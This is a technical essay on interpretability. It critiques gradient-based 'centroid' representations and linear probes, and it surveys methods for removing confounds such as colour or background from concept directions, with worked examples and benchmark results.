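Stopping at the logits creates a different problem. As *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) points out in connection with saliency maps, adding the same number to every logit does not change the predictions. Suppose that a network has two logits,

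$$\text{shape}+5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{colour}-0.5)\quad\text{and}\quad-\text{shape}+5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{colour}-0.5).$$

The prediction depends only on shape, because the colour terms are equal. But shape cancels in the sum, and the centroid is (0, 0) for blue garments and (0, 10) for red ones. A probe on these centroids would therefore detect colour, which has no effect on the prediction, and miss shape.

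*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the effect in a real image classifier, VGG19. The researchers altered the network so that gradient maps based on the logits highlighted the upper left corner of every image, while the predicted probabilities stayed the same. Because they made this change deliberately, the result does not show how often ordinary training causes the problem.

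Ordinary training has a related effect. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradients for an example's logits add up to zero, because the predicted probabilities and the correct ones both add up to 1. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of a final hidden unit's weights to all the classes. The centroid uses only this sum, so it weights each of these units by the sum's random initial value, not by how much the classifier relies on the unit. Weight decay shrinks these sums, and optimisers such as Adam can change them. Training still affects the centroid by shaping which hidden units are on.

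In GPT-2, the problem affects components in the middle of the network. The model subtracts the average of an activation's entries before any later layer reads it, so the sum of a block's outputs has no effect on later computation. The block's centroid measures how the input affects this sum. The centroid can still change when units switch, but its size does not measure those units' influence on the model's answer.

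A researcher can avoid some of these problems by replacing the vector of ones with weights that fit the question. For example, a weight of 1 for one class and −1 for another gives the gradient of the difference between their logits. In the two-logit example, this gradient is (2, 0) for both colours, so it includes shape but not colour. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* uses the same kind of contrast to correct saliency maps.

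### Is linear separation necessary for a network to use a feature?

Walker and colleagues use a lemma to explain why probes on activations find features that the network extracts but doesn't use. An input's activation pattern is the list of units that are on for it. If two groups of inputs have consistently different patterns, then according to the lemma, a hyperplane must separate their activations at some layer. Separation is therefore necessary for the network to treat the groups differently, but it isn't sufficient, because the network may have no unit whose boundary lies between them.

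Separation is clearly not sufficient. In the zero-weight case, a line separates red from blue, but colour has no effect.

The claim that separation is necessary is less secure. The proof assumes that if the patterns differ consistently, some unit must be on for only one of the groups. This doesn't follow. Suppose that shape and colour can each be 1 or −1, and a layer has two units, ReLU(shape) and ReLU(colour):

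| Group | Shape, colour | Units on | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | Both | (1, 1) |
| A | −1, −1 | Neither | (0, 0) |
| B | 1, −1 | Shape only | (1, 0) |
| B | −1, 1 | Colour only | (0, 1) |

No pattern occurs in both groups, but each unit is on for half of each group. No line separates the groups in the inputs or the activations, because both groups have the same average, (0, 0) for the inputs and (0.5, 0.5) for the activations. If the network adds the two units to get its output, the lemma fails at every layer. The centroids are then identical to the activations in the table, so a linear probe on centroids cannot separate the groups either.

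The lemma is true if "consistently different" means that a single unit is on for all of one group and none of the other, but then its conclusion adds little to its assumption. It also applies only to features that a linear readout can detect.

Activation patterns are also an imperfect measure of whether a network uses a feature. In the always-on case, colour changes the output without changing the pattern. The pattern can change with colour when the output does not, for example if a unit switches on for red but later layers give its output zero weight. The centroid of the whole network correctly leaves out colour in this example, because it multiplies the unit's slopes by those zero weights. These objections weaken the argument for the hypothesis, but they do not affect the centroid calculation, which does not depend on the lemma.

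### Other ways to take later layers into account

TCAV also uses gradients, but it takes the directional derivative ($\nabla f_k\cdot v$) of one class's score along a known concept direction $v$. In the always-on case, the derivative along colour is 3. With opposite outputs, when the garment is red, it is 3 for one output and −3 for the other. These don't cancel because TCAV treats each class separately. But TCAV can only test a direction it is given, so its results depend on how the researcher obtained $v$.

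*Observable Propagation* (2023) instead derives a direction from the model's weights. The researcher chooses a combination of outputs, such as the score for "she" minus the score for "he", and works backwards to find the direction that affects it. This is like replacing the vector of ones with a chosen contrast. With little data, the method outperformed probes on tasks such as predicting pronouns and detecting programming languages.

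The Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic, keeps every row of the Jacobian separate but averages the matrix over many prompts. According to *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a forum post about the method, computing the matrix requires one backward pass per output number, or 1,024 per prompt for GPT-2 Medium. Averaging discards the differences between inputs that centroids keep. In the gate case with equal numbers of red and blue garments, the average Jacobian is (0.5, 1.5), which shows that colour matters but not which garments it matters for.

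All of these methods use derivatives, which describe only the effects of very small changes. For a blue garment in the gate case, the derivative along colour is zero because the unit is off, but changing the garment to red raises the output by 2.5.

Intervention-trained directions, such as those from Distributed Alignment Search, do not have this limitation, because the researcher fits them to the effects of full swaps between activations. They can detect the use of colour in the gate, always-on and opposite-outputs cases, and in the zero-weight case no direction can produce the effect. But the researcher has to know what the output should be after each swap and train a new direction for every concept. And if the red and blue garments in every training pair also differ in shape, a direction that combines colour and shape can produce the right outputs just as well as colour alone.

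## What does the coloured FashionMNIST experiment establish?

Walker and colleagues' experiment with coloured clothing pictures is the main controlled test of whether centroids leave out features that a network doesn't use. It gives some evidence that colour is harder to read from centroids than from activations when the network has no reason to use it. Colour becomes readable from centroids as it becomes more correlated with garment type, but this would happen even if the centroids contained no colour, because a probe can guess the colour from the garment.

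### Ten colours for ten kinds of garment

FashionMNIST is a collection of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes, such as trousers, shirts and ankle boots. Walker and colleagues coloured the pictures with ten colours and set the correlation between colour and class at six different levels. At each level they trained five networks from different random starting weights. Each network has three convolutional layers, which extract features from the picture, followed by a two-layer classifier.

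They then trained two linear probes to predict the colour, one from the activation that enters the classifier and the other from the classifier's centroid for the same picture (the row-sum of its Jacobian). The centroid has as many numbers as the activation, so both probes had the same number of weights.

The probes could read colour from activations at every level of correlation, but from centroids only to the extent that colour correlated with the class. Walker and colleagues conclude that centroids are less susceptible to spurious features. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that the approach "inherently resists spurious correlations". They plot the average accuracies and standard deviations but don't give a table of the values or a formula for the correlation.

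### Trained probes in both arms

The experiment compares two inputs to the same kind of trained probe. It does not compare trained probes with centroid directions, so it has no bearing on whether class-mean differences are better than logistic regression.

Walker and colleagues also trained the probes to find colour itself, so the experiment does not test for a confound. A researcher could test for one by fitting a "boot" direction to the centroids of pictures in which most boots are red, then measuring how much redness the direction contains.

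They call colour spurious when the network extracts it without using it, so they count a fully correlated colour as a genuine feature. Researchers who study shortcuts use nearly the same data but treat such a colour as spurious. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) introduced Biased MNIST, in which each handwritten digit has its own background colour in 99% to 99.9% of the training pictures. The test set contains every pairing of digit and colour equally often, and a network that relies on colour there is considered to have failed. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) also trains on digits that mostly have their own colour and tests on digits with unrelated colours. By this standard, centroids that reveal a fully correlated colour may expose a spurious correlation, but they do not avoid it.

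### Guessing the colour from the garment

Suppose that each picture gets its class's colour with probability $p$, and otherwise a colour drawn at random from all ten. A probe that can tell the class but sees no colour at all can still guess the class's colour. It is right whenever the picture got that colour on purpose, and in a tenth of the remaining cases by luck:

$$\text{accuracy}=p+\frac{1-p}{10}.$$

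If the probe recognises the class only a share $a$ of the time, its accuracy is $pa+(1-p)/10$.

| $p$ | Class always recognised | Class recognised 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 46% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 74% |
| 1 | 100% | 90% |

This is a lower bound for any representation from which a linear probe can predict the class, provided that the probe is well fitted and its images have the same correlation as the network's. Renaming the ten outputs of a linear probe for garment types turns it into a probe for colours. A classifier's centroids almost certainly indicate the class, since different garments activate different units. Their curve should therefore rise with the correlation even if no network used colour.

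At full correlation, the colour labels are the class labels renamed, so even perfect accuracy could not show that the centroids contain colour. At lower levels, only accuracy above the floor is evidence of colour. If a probe scored 82% at $p=0.8$, a researcher might conclude that the network uses colour and that the centroids capture this, even though both could be insensitive to colour.

Drawing the floor on the published plot would be a quick first check, but its position depends on how Walker and colleagues define correlation. In the mixture above, $p$ equals Cramér's V, a standard measure of association between categories. Biased MNIST instead uses $\rho$, the total probability that a picture has its class's colour, with the remaining probability divided among the other nine colours. Under that definition, random colouring corresponds to $\rho=0.1$, and a probe that uses only the class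 scores exactly $\rho$ whenever $\rho \geq 0.1$. Hermann and Lampinen define the correlation between their shapes and colours in the same way. A point at 0.2 on the horizontal axis would have a floor of 28% under the first definition and 20% under the second. Without the definition and the values behind the curve, one can say only that the reported pattern is what the class alone would produce.

How much networks use colour may also follow a very different curve. In Hermann and Lampinen's shape classifiers, training made a correlated colour slightly easier to decode from the activations at a match probability of 0.9, but generally not at lower ones. They measured what the activations contained, not what the networks used. Also, some FashionMNIST garments, such as shirts and coats, are hard to tell apart by shape, so colour could help with those at moderate correlations. Still, a steady rise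 in the centroid curve would be weak evidence that the use of colour rises steadily.

### What the random colours show

The strongest part of the experiment is the setting where colours are random. The class then carries no information about colour, so the argument about guessing doesn't apply. In this setting, colour was readable from activations but hard to read from centroids, as the Linear Centroids Hypothesis predicts.

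The result has at least one other explanation, that centroids lose information of every kind. If the classifier has the usual ReLU between its two layers, the picture affects the centroid only through which hidden units it turns on. The centroid then misses any colour information that acts through units that stay on, even if the network uses it.

Later layers can also obscure a feature without being trained to ignore it. In an untrained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, Hermann and Lampinen found that shape, texture and colour all became harder to read from one fully connected layer to the next. A useful baseline for the clothing experiment would be a network with the same trained convolutional layers but random weights in the classifier. If colour were just as hard to read from the centroids in that random classifier, training the classifier would not explain the result.

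A probe on the classifier's ten logits would be another good baseline. The logits also contain only what has passed through the classifier, and probing them takes no extra work. Colour that a network ignores should be missing from the logits too, so centroids need to improve on this baseline, for instance by revealing an effect of colour on the decision that isn't visible in the logits.

Two technical choices could affect the result. The first is how the inputs are scaled. Centroids and activations may differ greatly in scale, and a probe with a fixed penalty or a limited number of training steps does worse on small inputs, so the researcher should standardise both. The second is the use of the vector of ones, since a function added equally to every logit changes the centroid but not the predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods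 for Model Interpretability*, point out that such a function also leaves the training loss unchanged, so minimising the loss does not require removing it. Repeating the experiment with the gradient of a difference between two logits would avoid this second problem.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The simplest control is to fit and test all the colour probes on new pictures in which every garment appears equally often in every colour. The networks keep the correlations they were trained with, but the class no longer predicts the colour, so the floor is 10% for all 30 networks. Probing within a single class, such as boots, also works if the boots appear equally often in all ten colours. With the original colour frequencies at $p=0.8$, a probe that always gives the boots' usual colour would be right 82% of the time.

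A probe fitted within one class can also detect a colour signal that a probe fitted to all the garments misses. If red moves the centroids of boots in one direction and the centroids of shirts in another, no single direction will capture both.

The second control measures whether each network uses colour. The researcher redraws every test garment in the other nine colours and records how often the predicted class changes, along with the change in the gap between the top two logits, which reveals smaller effects. Together, the two controls have four possible outcomes:

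| Colour readable from centroids, with balanced colours | Recolouring changes the output | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Centroids reveal a feature the network uses |
| Yes | No | Centroids keep an unused feature |
| No | Yes | Centroids miss a feature the network uses |
| No | No | Centroids leave out an unused feature, if an untrained classifier's centroids do reveal colour |

The hypothesis predicts the first and last rows. At high correlations, Walker and colleagues' data cannot distinguish between any of these rows, because the class predicts the colour and they did not report the effect of recolouring.

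Networks trained on the same correlation can depend on colour to different degrees. Goyal and colleagues compared pictures of coloured digits with versions of the same pictures in each of 13 colours. The link between colour and class tended to affect a larger network more than it affected a simple convolutional network.

If redrawing single pictures is impractical, a decorrelated test set gives a coarser measure. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) uses one with a network much like Walker and colleagues', which also has three convolutional layers and a two-layer classifier and is trained five times. The network is trained on handwritten digits with a watermark on every 6. One test set keeps that rule, and the other has the watermark on 20% of its pictures, spread evenly across the classes. A network that depends on the watermark should do worse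 on the second set. The equivalent for the clothing networks is to compare accuracy on pictures coloured as in training with accuracy on randomly coloured ones.

A researcher who has only the original pictures can still control for the class. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a method in which one probe receives the class label and a vector of zeros, and a second receives the class label and the centroid. The second probe's improvement in cross-entropy estimates what the centroid adds beyond the class label. Subtracting the class-only score from a centroid-only probe's score would be less reliable, because centroids may reveal the class less accurately than the label does, and that loss could hide a real colour signal.

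Conditional probing works best when the correlation between class and colour is low. Ten equally common colours carry 3.3 bits of information, and knowing the class leaves 2.4 of them unexplained at $p=0.5$, 0.7 at $p=0.9$ and none at $p=1$. At $p=1$ the centroid can't add any information about colour beyond what the class gives, so testing whether it contains colour requires new pictures.

### Truth probes and feature dictionaries

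Walker and colleagues' other experiments mostly use pretrained networks, in which nobody knows which features go unused. In one of these experiments, they computed the difference in class means between Marks and Tegmark's likely and unlikely texts, using either the activations or the centroids of a block in the twelfth layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They then used each direction to classify statements as true or false. The centroid direction generalised better, and they infer that centroids capture the act of producing a truthful statement.

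However, the training labels distinguished only likely from unlikely words, so a better detector of plausibility would also score higher on Marks and Tegmark's plain statements. Testing the centroid direction on their negated translations, where truth and plausibility are negatively correlated, would show which of the two it detects.

In another experiment, they trained two sparse autoencoders on the last block of DINOv2, one on activations and one on centroids. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features and describes each input with a few of them. The pictures came from the ten classes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Probes on the centroid dictionary's features classified new pictures more accurately than probes on the activation dictionary's, and more of the centroid dictionary's features were active on those pictures.

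Walker and colleagues also compared the DINOv2 dictionaries with ones from the newer DINOv3. Most features in the centroid dictionary had a close counterpart, but many in the activation dictionary had a best cosine similarity of only about 0.4. They regard these poorly matched features as spurious artefacts because they assume that good models converge on the same features. But a feature found only in DINOv2 may still affect its output, so the lack of a counterpart doesn't show that the network leaves the feature unused. Better classification is also weak evidence of filtering, since it could mean that centroids carry more information about the class, as they probably do in the clothing experiment. No intervention tested whether the network used the features in either dictionary.

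One of their examples shows that centroids can keep colour. They took a picture of a golf ball and looked for the eight pictures that activated the most similar sets of features. All eight showed white balls with black text when they used the centroid dictionary, while the activation dictionary gave a mix of white and orange balls. They present this as a sign of more coherent features, and it may be, but we don't know whether DINOv2 uses a golf ball's colour at all.

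### A neuron for "an" and saliency maps

The test on GPT-2 Large comes closer to measuring what the model uses, because earlier work had identified a neuron in layer 31 that makes the model predict the word "an". Walker and colleagues altered each neuron of the layer in turn and measured the relative change in the block's centroid, averaged over 256 points near the activation for a prompt about picking fruit from an apple tree. The known neuron ranked at about the 99.8th percentile, which leaves around ten of the layer's 5,120 neurons to check by hand, so the measure is a useful filter. However, the experiment covers only one neuron and one prompt, and it tests whether centroids respond to an important feature without testing whether they ignore unimportant ones.

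Centroids can also serve as saliency maps when the component starts at the input picture. They show recognisable outlines when averaged over small random changes to the picture. The outlines are sharper in networks trained to withstand adversarial changes and absent in networks with random weights. Their absence in random networks counts in favour of centroids, since some earlier saliency methods gave similar maps for trained and untrained networks.

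A clear map does not prove that the network bases its decision on what the map highlights. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that the gradients of logits reflect an implicit model of what images of each class look like, and that this model can be good or bad independently of how well the network classifies. When they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 images to improve this implicit model, its gradient maps improved but its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%.

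### Cost

Walker and colleagues put the extra time for computing centroids at around 10–15%, which fits two of their three measurements but not the one on Llama:

| Experiment | With centroids | With activations |
|---|---|---|
| Feature extraction from DINO | 8.7 s | 7.8 s |
| Handwritten digits | 881 s | 771 s |
| Truth probes on Llama-3.1-8B | 2,329 s | 470 s |

On Llama, centroids took five times as long. The researchers consider this minor next to the time needed to load the model and save results. It would matter more to someone monitoring a language model continuously, because the extra time would be added to every input. The colour experiment needs far less computation, with 30 small networks and a public dataset, yet as of December 2026 no independent group appears to have published a replication or a reply.

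## What removes a confound that class centroids keep?

Several methods can remove a confound from a concept direction, and they differ mainly in what the researcher has to know. Whitening needs only concept labels, but it assumes that the confound accounts for much of the variance in the activations. Averaging within groups also needs confound labels and examples in which only one of the two, concept or confound, is present.

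The table compares five methods on the simulated garments from earlier, in which colour is five times as strong as stripes and the two agree 90% of the time. It gives the angle between each method's result and the true stripe direction, first when the colour direction is perpendicular to the stripe direction and then when the two are 60 degrees apart.

| Method | Needs colour labels | Angle, colour at 90° | Angle, colour at 60° |
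|---|---|---|---|
| Plain class-mean difference | No | 76° | 49° |
| Whitening | No | 0.2° | 30° |
| Making the stripe and colour directions perpendicular | Yes | 33° | 6° |
| Projecting out the estimated colour direction | Yes | 9° | 37° |
| Averaging within each colour | Yes | 0° | 0° |

### Whitening

A max-margin probe is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This favours large features. A garment's colour coordinate is about 5 or −5, and its stripe coordinate is about 1 or −1. Changing the score by 1 therefore takes a weight of 0.2 on colour or 1 on stripes. The squared weights are 0.04 and 1, so using colour adds only 4% as much to the vector's squared length.

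Holstege and colleagues derive the general rule. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the activations along their $k$-th principal component, and let $v_k$ be the probe's weight on that component after rescaling it to a variance of 1. The quantity that the probe minimises is then

$$\lVert w\rVert^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

Relying on a high-variance component adds little to this sum. The usual penalty on squared weights in logistic regression has the same effect. Whitening removes this effect by setting every $\lambda_k$ to 1. Standardising does not, because it rescales each number in the activation separately, and correlated numbers can still combine into a high-variance direction.

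Colour alone misclassifies 10% of the garments, so a probe that relies on it must handle those some other way. In a high-dimensional space, it can memorise them. Holstege and colleagues tested this by adding coordinates of noise to 1,000 simulated examples. Each example's noise has an expected squared length of 400 and is nearly perpendicular to every other example's, so a small weight along it can correct that example with little effect on the others. Moving a score by 2 this way adds only 4/400 = 0.01 to the squared length of the weights. Correcting all 100 or so exceptions adds about 1, roughly as much as relying on stripes does, so the probe with the shortest weight vector combines stripes, colour and memorised noise.

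Memorised noise does not help on new examples. On a counterbalanced test set, the ordinary probe got worse as the number of noise coordinates increased. The whitened probe was almost perfect when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, and it still did much better than the ordinary probe when there were more.

The same correction works for class centroids. With balanced labels and more noise coordinates than examples, the max-margin probe on whitened data is exactly

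$$w=\frac{1}{n-1}\,\hat\Sigma^{\dagger}X^{\top}y\;\propto\;\hat\Sigma^{\dagger}(\mu^+-\mu^-),$$

where the rows of $X$ are the centred activations, $y$ holds the labels 1 and −1, and $\hat\Sigma^{\dagger}$ is the (pseudo)inverse of the estimated covariance matrix. This is a class-mean difference with the correction that Marks and Tegmark use for classification. As the dataset grows, its weights on stripes and colour approach 0.973 and 0.004, the same as those of the least-squares probe in the earlier example.

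The correction can change the direction substantially. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) shows that the direction stays the same only if the class-mean difference is an eigenvector of the within-class covariance matrix. The cosine between the original and corrected directions is at least $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest within-class variance to the smallest. For the garments, $\kappa$ is 925, so the bound allows the two directions to be nearly perpendicular.

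A whitened direction is still a filter, like the least-squares weights, so it suits detection better than editing.

### Results on birds, faces and sentences

Holstege and colleagues tried whitening on three standard benchmarks, fine-tuning a network on each and fitting a logistic probe to its last layer. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the confound is the background. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the confound is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge how two sentences are related, and the confound is the presence of negation words.

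On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over unprocessed activations and 23.6 points over standardised ones. It also produced a statistically significant gain on CelebA but not on MultiNLI. Newer networks gave similar results, except that standardising worked about as well as whitening on CelebA.

On all three datasets, the whitened probe relied on lower-variance directions than the ordinary probe did. This helps only if the confound is in the high-variance directions, because whitening makes a low-variance confound easier for the probe to use. Holstege and colleagues suggest that whitening failed on MultiNLI because negation words may not be in the high-variance directions, and because a classifier may need them for the task anyway.

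Decorrelating activations doesn't guarantee concepts free of confounds either. Concept whitening, a related method, decorrelates a layer's activations and then rotates them so that each axis matches a named concept. It aligns each axis using example images of the concept, so the axis can also capture other things in those images. *ConceptBasis* (2026) gives the example of an "airplane" axis that also captures sky.

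### How much to shrink the covariance

Whitening seems to contradict the advice in *Pretty Linear Liars* to use ridge regression, which takes weight away from low-variance directions. For a yes/no concept with class-mean difference $d$, both are cases of the earlier ridge formula:

$$w\;\propto\;(\hat\Sigma+sI)^{-1}d .$$

Setting $s=0$ gives full whitening, and $s=\lambda/n$ gives ridge regression. One paper starts with a max-margin probe, which puts too much weight on a large confound. The other starts with an unpenalised least-squares probe, which has the opposite problem of putting too much weight on sampling noise in low-variance directions.

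A small amount of shrinkage can avoid both errors. Suppose the researcher has 10,000 garments whose activations also contain an irrelevant direction with a variance of 0.000001. At $s=0$, that direction typically gets about as much weight as stripes by chance, which turns the probe 45 degrees away from the concept. At $s=0.01$, the irrelevant direction's weight falls to about 0.0001, while the tilt towards colour rises only from 0.2 to 0.5 degrees. At $s=0.5$, the probe points mostly towards colour, as in the earlier ridge example.

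Holstege and colleagues use an estimator that adjusts each variance separately instead of adding the same $s$ to all of them. The adjustment is meant to bring the estimated covariance matrix closer to the true one. In their simulation, whitening without it did badly when the number of noise coordinates was close to the number of examples. On the three benchmarks, the adjustment made no significant difference.

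Better covariance estimates correct only for sampling noise. The small transformer in *Pretty Linear Liars* had no sampling noise, and its least-squares probe still failed at steering. Someone who wants to intervene along a direction should therefore choose the amount of shrinkage by testing how well interventions along it work.

Examples of other concepts can also help when nobody has labelled the confound. Xenos and colleagues look for directions along which one concept's activations spread out more than those of the other concepts. They compute these directions as the leading eigenvectors of

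$$S_t-r\,\bar S,$$

where $S_t$ measures the target concept's spread around the average of all the concepts, $\bar S$ is the average spread of the others, and $r$ sets how strongly to penalise it. They then keep only the part of the steering vector that lies in these directions.

In their experiment with a planted topic, this reduced the skewed vector's cosine similarity with the topic to 0.071. The vector's steering score rose to 0.543, almost as high as when they used topic labels to remove the topic. The method can identify the topic as a nuisance because the other concepts' prompts also vary along it. It would probably keep a confound that varies only among the target concept's examples.

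### Averaging within groups

With confound labels, the researcher can compare striped and plain garments of the same colour. In the notation of the bias formula, the average activations of striped red and plain red garments are $\theta_c+\gamma\theta_s$ and $-\theta_c+\gamma\theta_s$. Their difference is $2\theta_c$, because the colour term cancels. It cancels among blue garments too, so the average of the two differences is

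$$\tfrac12\Big[(\mu_{\text{striped, red}}-\mu_{\text{plain, red}})+(\mu_{\text{striped, blue}}-\mu_{\text{plain, blue}})\Big]=2\,\theta_c .$$

With the average activations from the simulation, both differences are (2, 0). The result is exact for any correlation below 1, any strength of colour and any angle between the two directions. Marks and Tegmark cancelled part of a confound in a similar way, without labelling it, when they pooled plain and negated statements.

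Removing the confound this way increases sampling error, because small groups have noisy averages. With 450, 50, 50 and 450 garments in the four groups, the expected squared error is 2.8 times as large as with 250 in each. That is the error you would expect from only 360 garments split evenly among the groups.

The derivation also assumes that stripes shift the activation in the same way whatever the colour. Comparing the two differences before averaging them tests this. If their directions differ by more than sampling error explains, no single vector describes the concept in both groups.

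Refitting a classifier on balanced groups applies the same idea to trained probes. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on confounded data, then replaced the last layer with one fitted on a small dataset with the same number of examples from each group. To use more of the data, they repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. The table shows accuracy in per cent. CivilComments is a dataset of toxic and neutral online comments, where the confounds are mentions of demographic groups such as women or Muslims.

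| Dataset | Worst group, original | Worst group, refitted | Average, original | Average, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The average falls because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where relying on the confound helps. On these benchmarks, refitting one layer did about as well as Group DRO, which retrains the whole network with group labels for all the training data.

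Later methods need fewer labels. Automatic Feature Reweighting refits the last layer on held-out examples, giving more weight to the ones the original network performs poorly on. NeuronTune uses no group labels and removes the coordinates that have high values when the network makes mistakes. Holstege and colleagues found that whitening first improved both balanced refitting and Automatic Feature Reweighting on Waterbirds. On other datasets, it mostly made no significant difference to worst-group accuracy.

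A classifier's mistakes can also reveal a confound nobody has thought of. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) split a network's activations into about ten additive parts per class. For each misclassified picture, they moved the activation a step towards the correct answer and recorded which parts appeared or disappeared. If the network uses the sea to recognise water birds, the step adds the "sea" part to the activation for a water bird it missed and removes that part from the activation for a land bird it mistook for a water bird.

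Suppressing the parts with the strongest pattern raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and by up to 10.4 points on CelebA, though no part matched gender closely on CelebA. The method also has to learn from the classifier's mistakes, and there may be very few of these on data with the same confound as the training set.

### Separating or deleting directions

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* starts from class-mean differences for many concepts and adjusts them together. Its loss keeps each direction close to its class-mean difference and penalises any pair of directions that are not perpendicular. On faces and synthetic birds, the directions became almost perpendicular and their ability to detect their concepts hardly changed, though a very heavy penalty did reduce it. In a generative model, adding the original "necktie" direction also gave people moustaches and glasses,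 while the adjusted direction mostly added a necktie.

A test with two planted features gives clearer evidence. The study added a timestamp to 40% of the blond pictures and 0.5% of the others, and a white box to 50% of the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of those without. The network learned to use the timestamp as a shortcut. Subtracting the original timestamp direction from its activations slightly improved accuracy on pictures with timestamps but greatly reduced it on pictures without them. Subtracting the adjusted direction instead let the network do well on both.

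The method cannot determine whether the true directions are perpendicular, or how to divide the correction between them. In the garment example, the class-mean differences for stripes and colour point along (1, 4) and (0.8, 5), only 5 degrees apart. The nearest perpendicular pair puts each direction 33 degrees from its true position. Colour is so strong that the new stripe direction still misclassifies the striped blue garments. When the true colour direction lies 60 degrees from stripes, the new stripe direction is only 6 degrees off, but this is a coincidence, because the new colour direction is 36 degrees off.

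Another option is to project out the confound, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did with the directions learned from false positives. This removes everything the concept direction shares with the confound, including any part that belongs to the concept. Suppose stripes lie along (1, 0) and colour along (0.5, 0.87). Projecting out colour leaves (0.75, −0.43), which has lost a quarter of its squared length and points 30 degrees away from stripes, so it is now a filter rather than a pattern.

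The colour direction is usually confounded too, because red garments are more often striped. Projecting out the difference between the colour class means therefore also removes some of the stripe signal, even when the true colour and stripe directions are perpendicular.

Deletion methods differ in how much other information they remove along with the confound. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that repeatedly training a probe and deleting its direction makes random changes to activations. They found mean projection and LEACE more targeted. Mean projection removes only the class-mean difference, and LEACE prevents any linear classifier from detecting the confound while changing the activations as little as possible.

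SPLICE, the method in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, deletes the activations' covariance with the confound and also requires their covariance with the concept to stay unchanged. This second requirement helps when the rest of the network stays frozen. It makes no difference to a probe that the researcher refits without a penalty, because every projection that deletes the same direction then gives the same predictions. SPLICE also doesn't correct a confounded class-mean difference. For a yes/no concept, that difference is proportional to the covariance that SPLICE preserves, so it still points along (1, 4).

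A researcher who can measure the effect of colour with stripes held fixed can subtract it instead of projecting. Let $\delta=2\gamma\theta_s$ be the average change in activation from blue to red. By the bias formula,

$$d-\rho\,\delta=2\,\theta_c .$$

For the garments, this gives (2, 8) − 0.8 × (0, 10) = (2, 0). Subtraction removes the colour that the correlation added and keeps any genuine overlap between the two directions.

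### When concept and confound always occur together

Suppose every striped garment is red and every plain one is blue. A researcher looking for stripes and another looking for colour would collect the same pictures and give them the same labels. Any method that uses only these data will give both researchers the same direction. Averaging within colours fails because there are no plain red garments to compare with the striped ones. SPLICE fails because it would have to both delete and preserve the same covariance.

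Extra assumptions, such as a rule that the weaker feature is always the concept, can determine which feature is the concept, but the data cannot be used to check them. This problem can remain even when the confound and the concept are imperfectly correlated. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, studied how to learn features whose relation to the label stays stable across environments, such as different hospitals. They proved that this is impossible without further assumptions or information when examples have no environment labels. Whitening can work without these labels only because it assumes that confounds have high variance.

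The most useful new examples have either the concept or the confound but not both, here striped blue and plain red garments. Pairs that differ only in the confound also work and need no concept labels. Fel and colleagues trained DINOv2 on 2,066 images of birds whose type always matched the background. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%.

They then showed the model 64 other birds, each on both backgrounds, and averaged the differences between each bird's two activations to get a background direction. Penalising the model for relying on this direction raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%. Such pairs also provide the $\delta$ for the subtraction formula. In the garment example with a perfect correlation, subtracting $\delta$ gives (2, 10) − (0, 10) = (2, 0).

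A perfect correlation in the network's own training data is less of an obstacle, as long as the probe's data are balanced. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which bird type and background were perfectly correlated, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. It reached 94% on the same birds against a plain grey background, so the network had learned to recognise both birds and backgrounds.

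In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues made images with an easy digit on top and a harder picture below. When both always matched the label, the networks relied entirely on the top digit. A probe fitted on balanced groups could still classify the lower picture accurately if it showed another digit or a garment, but not if it showed a car or a truck.

### An order of checks

Someone extracting a concept direction could proceed as follows:

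1. **Decide what the direction is for.** A whitened or trained probe suits detection. For editing activations, a difference of means is the better starting point.
2. **Look for confounds.** Compute both the class-mean difference and a whitened direction, and inspect the examples that they classify differently. In the garment data, these are the striped blue and plain red garments. The probe's false positives are another place to look.
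3. **Count.** Label each suspected confound in a sample of the data and compare how often it occurs with and without the concept. A gap of 0.1 can matter if the network represents the confound strongly.
4. **Fill the empty groups.** If concept and confound never or hardly ever disagree, collect examples in which they do, or edit existing ones.
5. **Compare the groups.** Compute a class-mean difference within each value of the confound. If the differences agree, average them. If they disagree, use a separate direction for each group.
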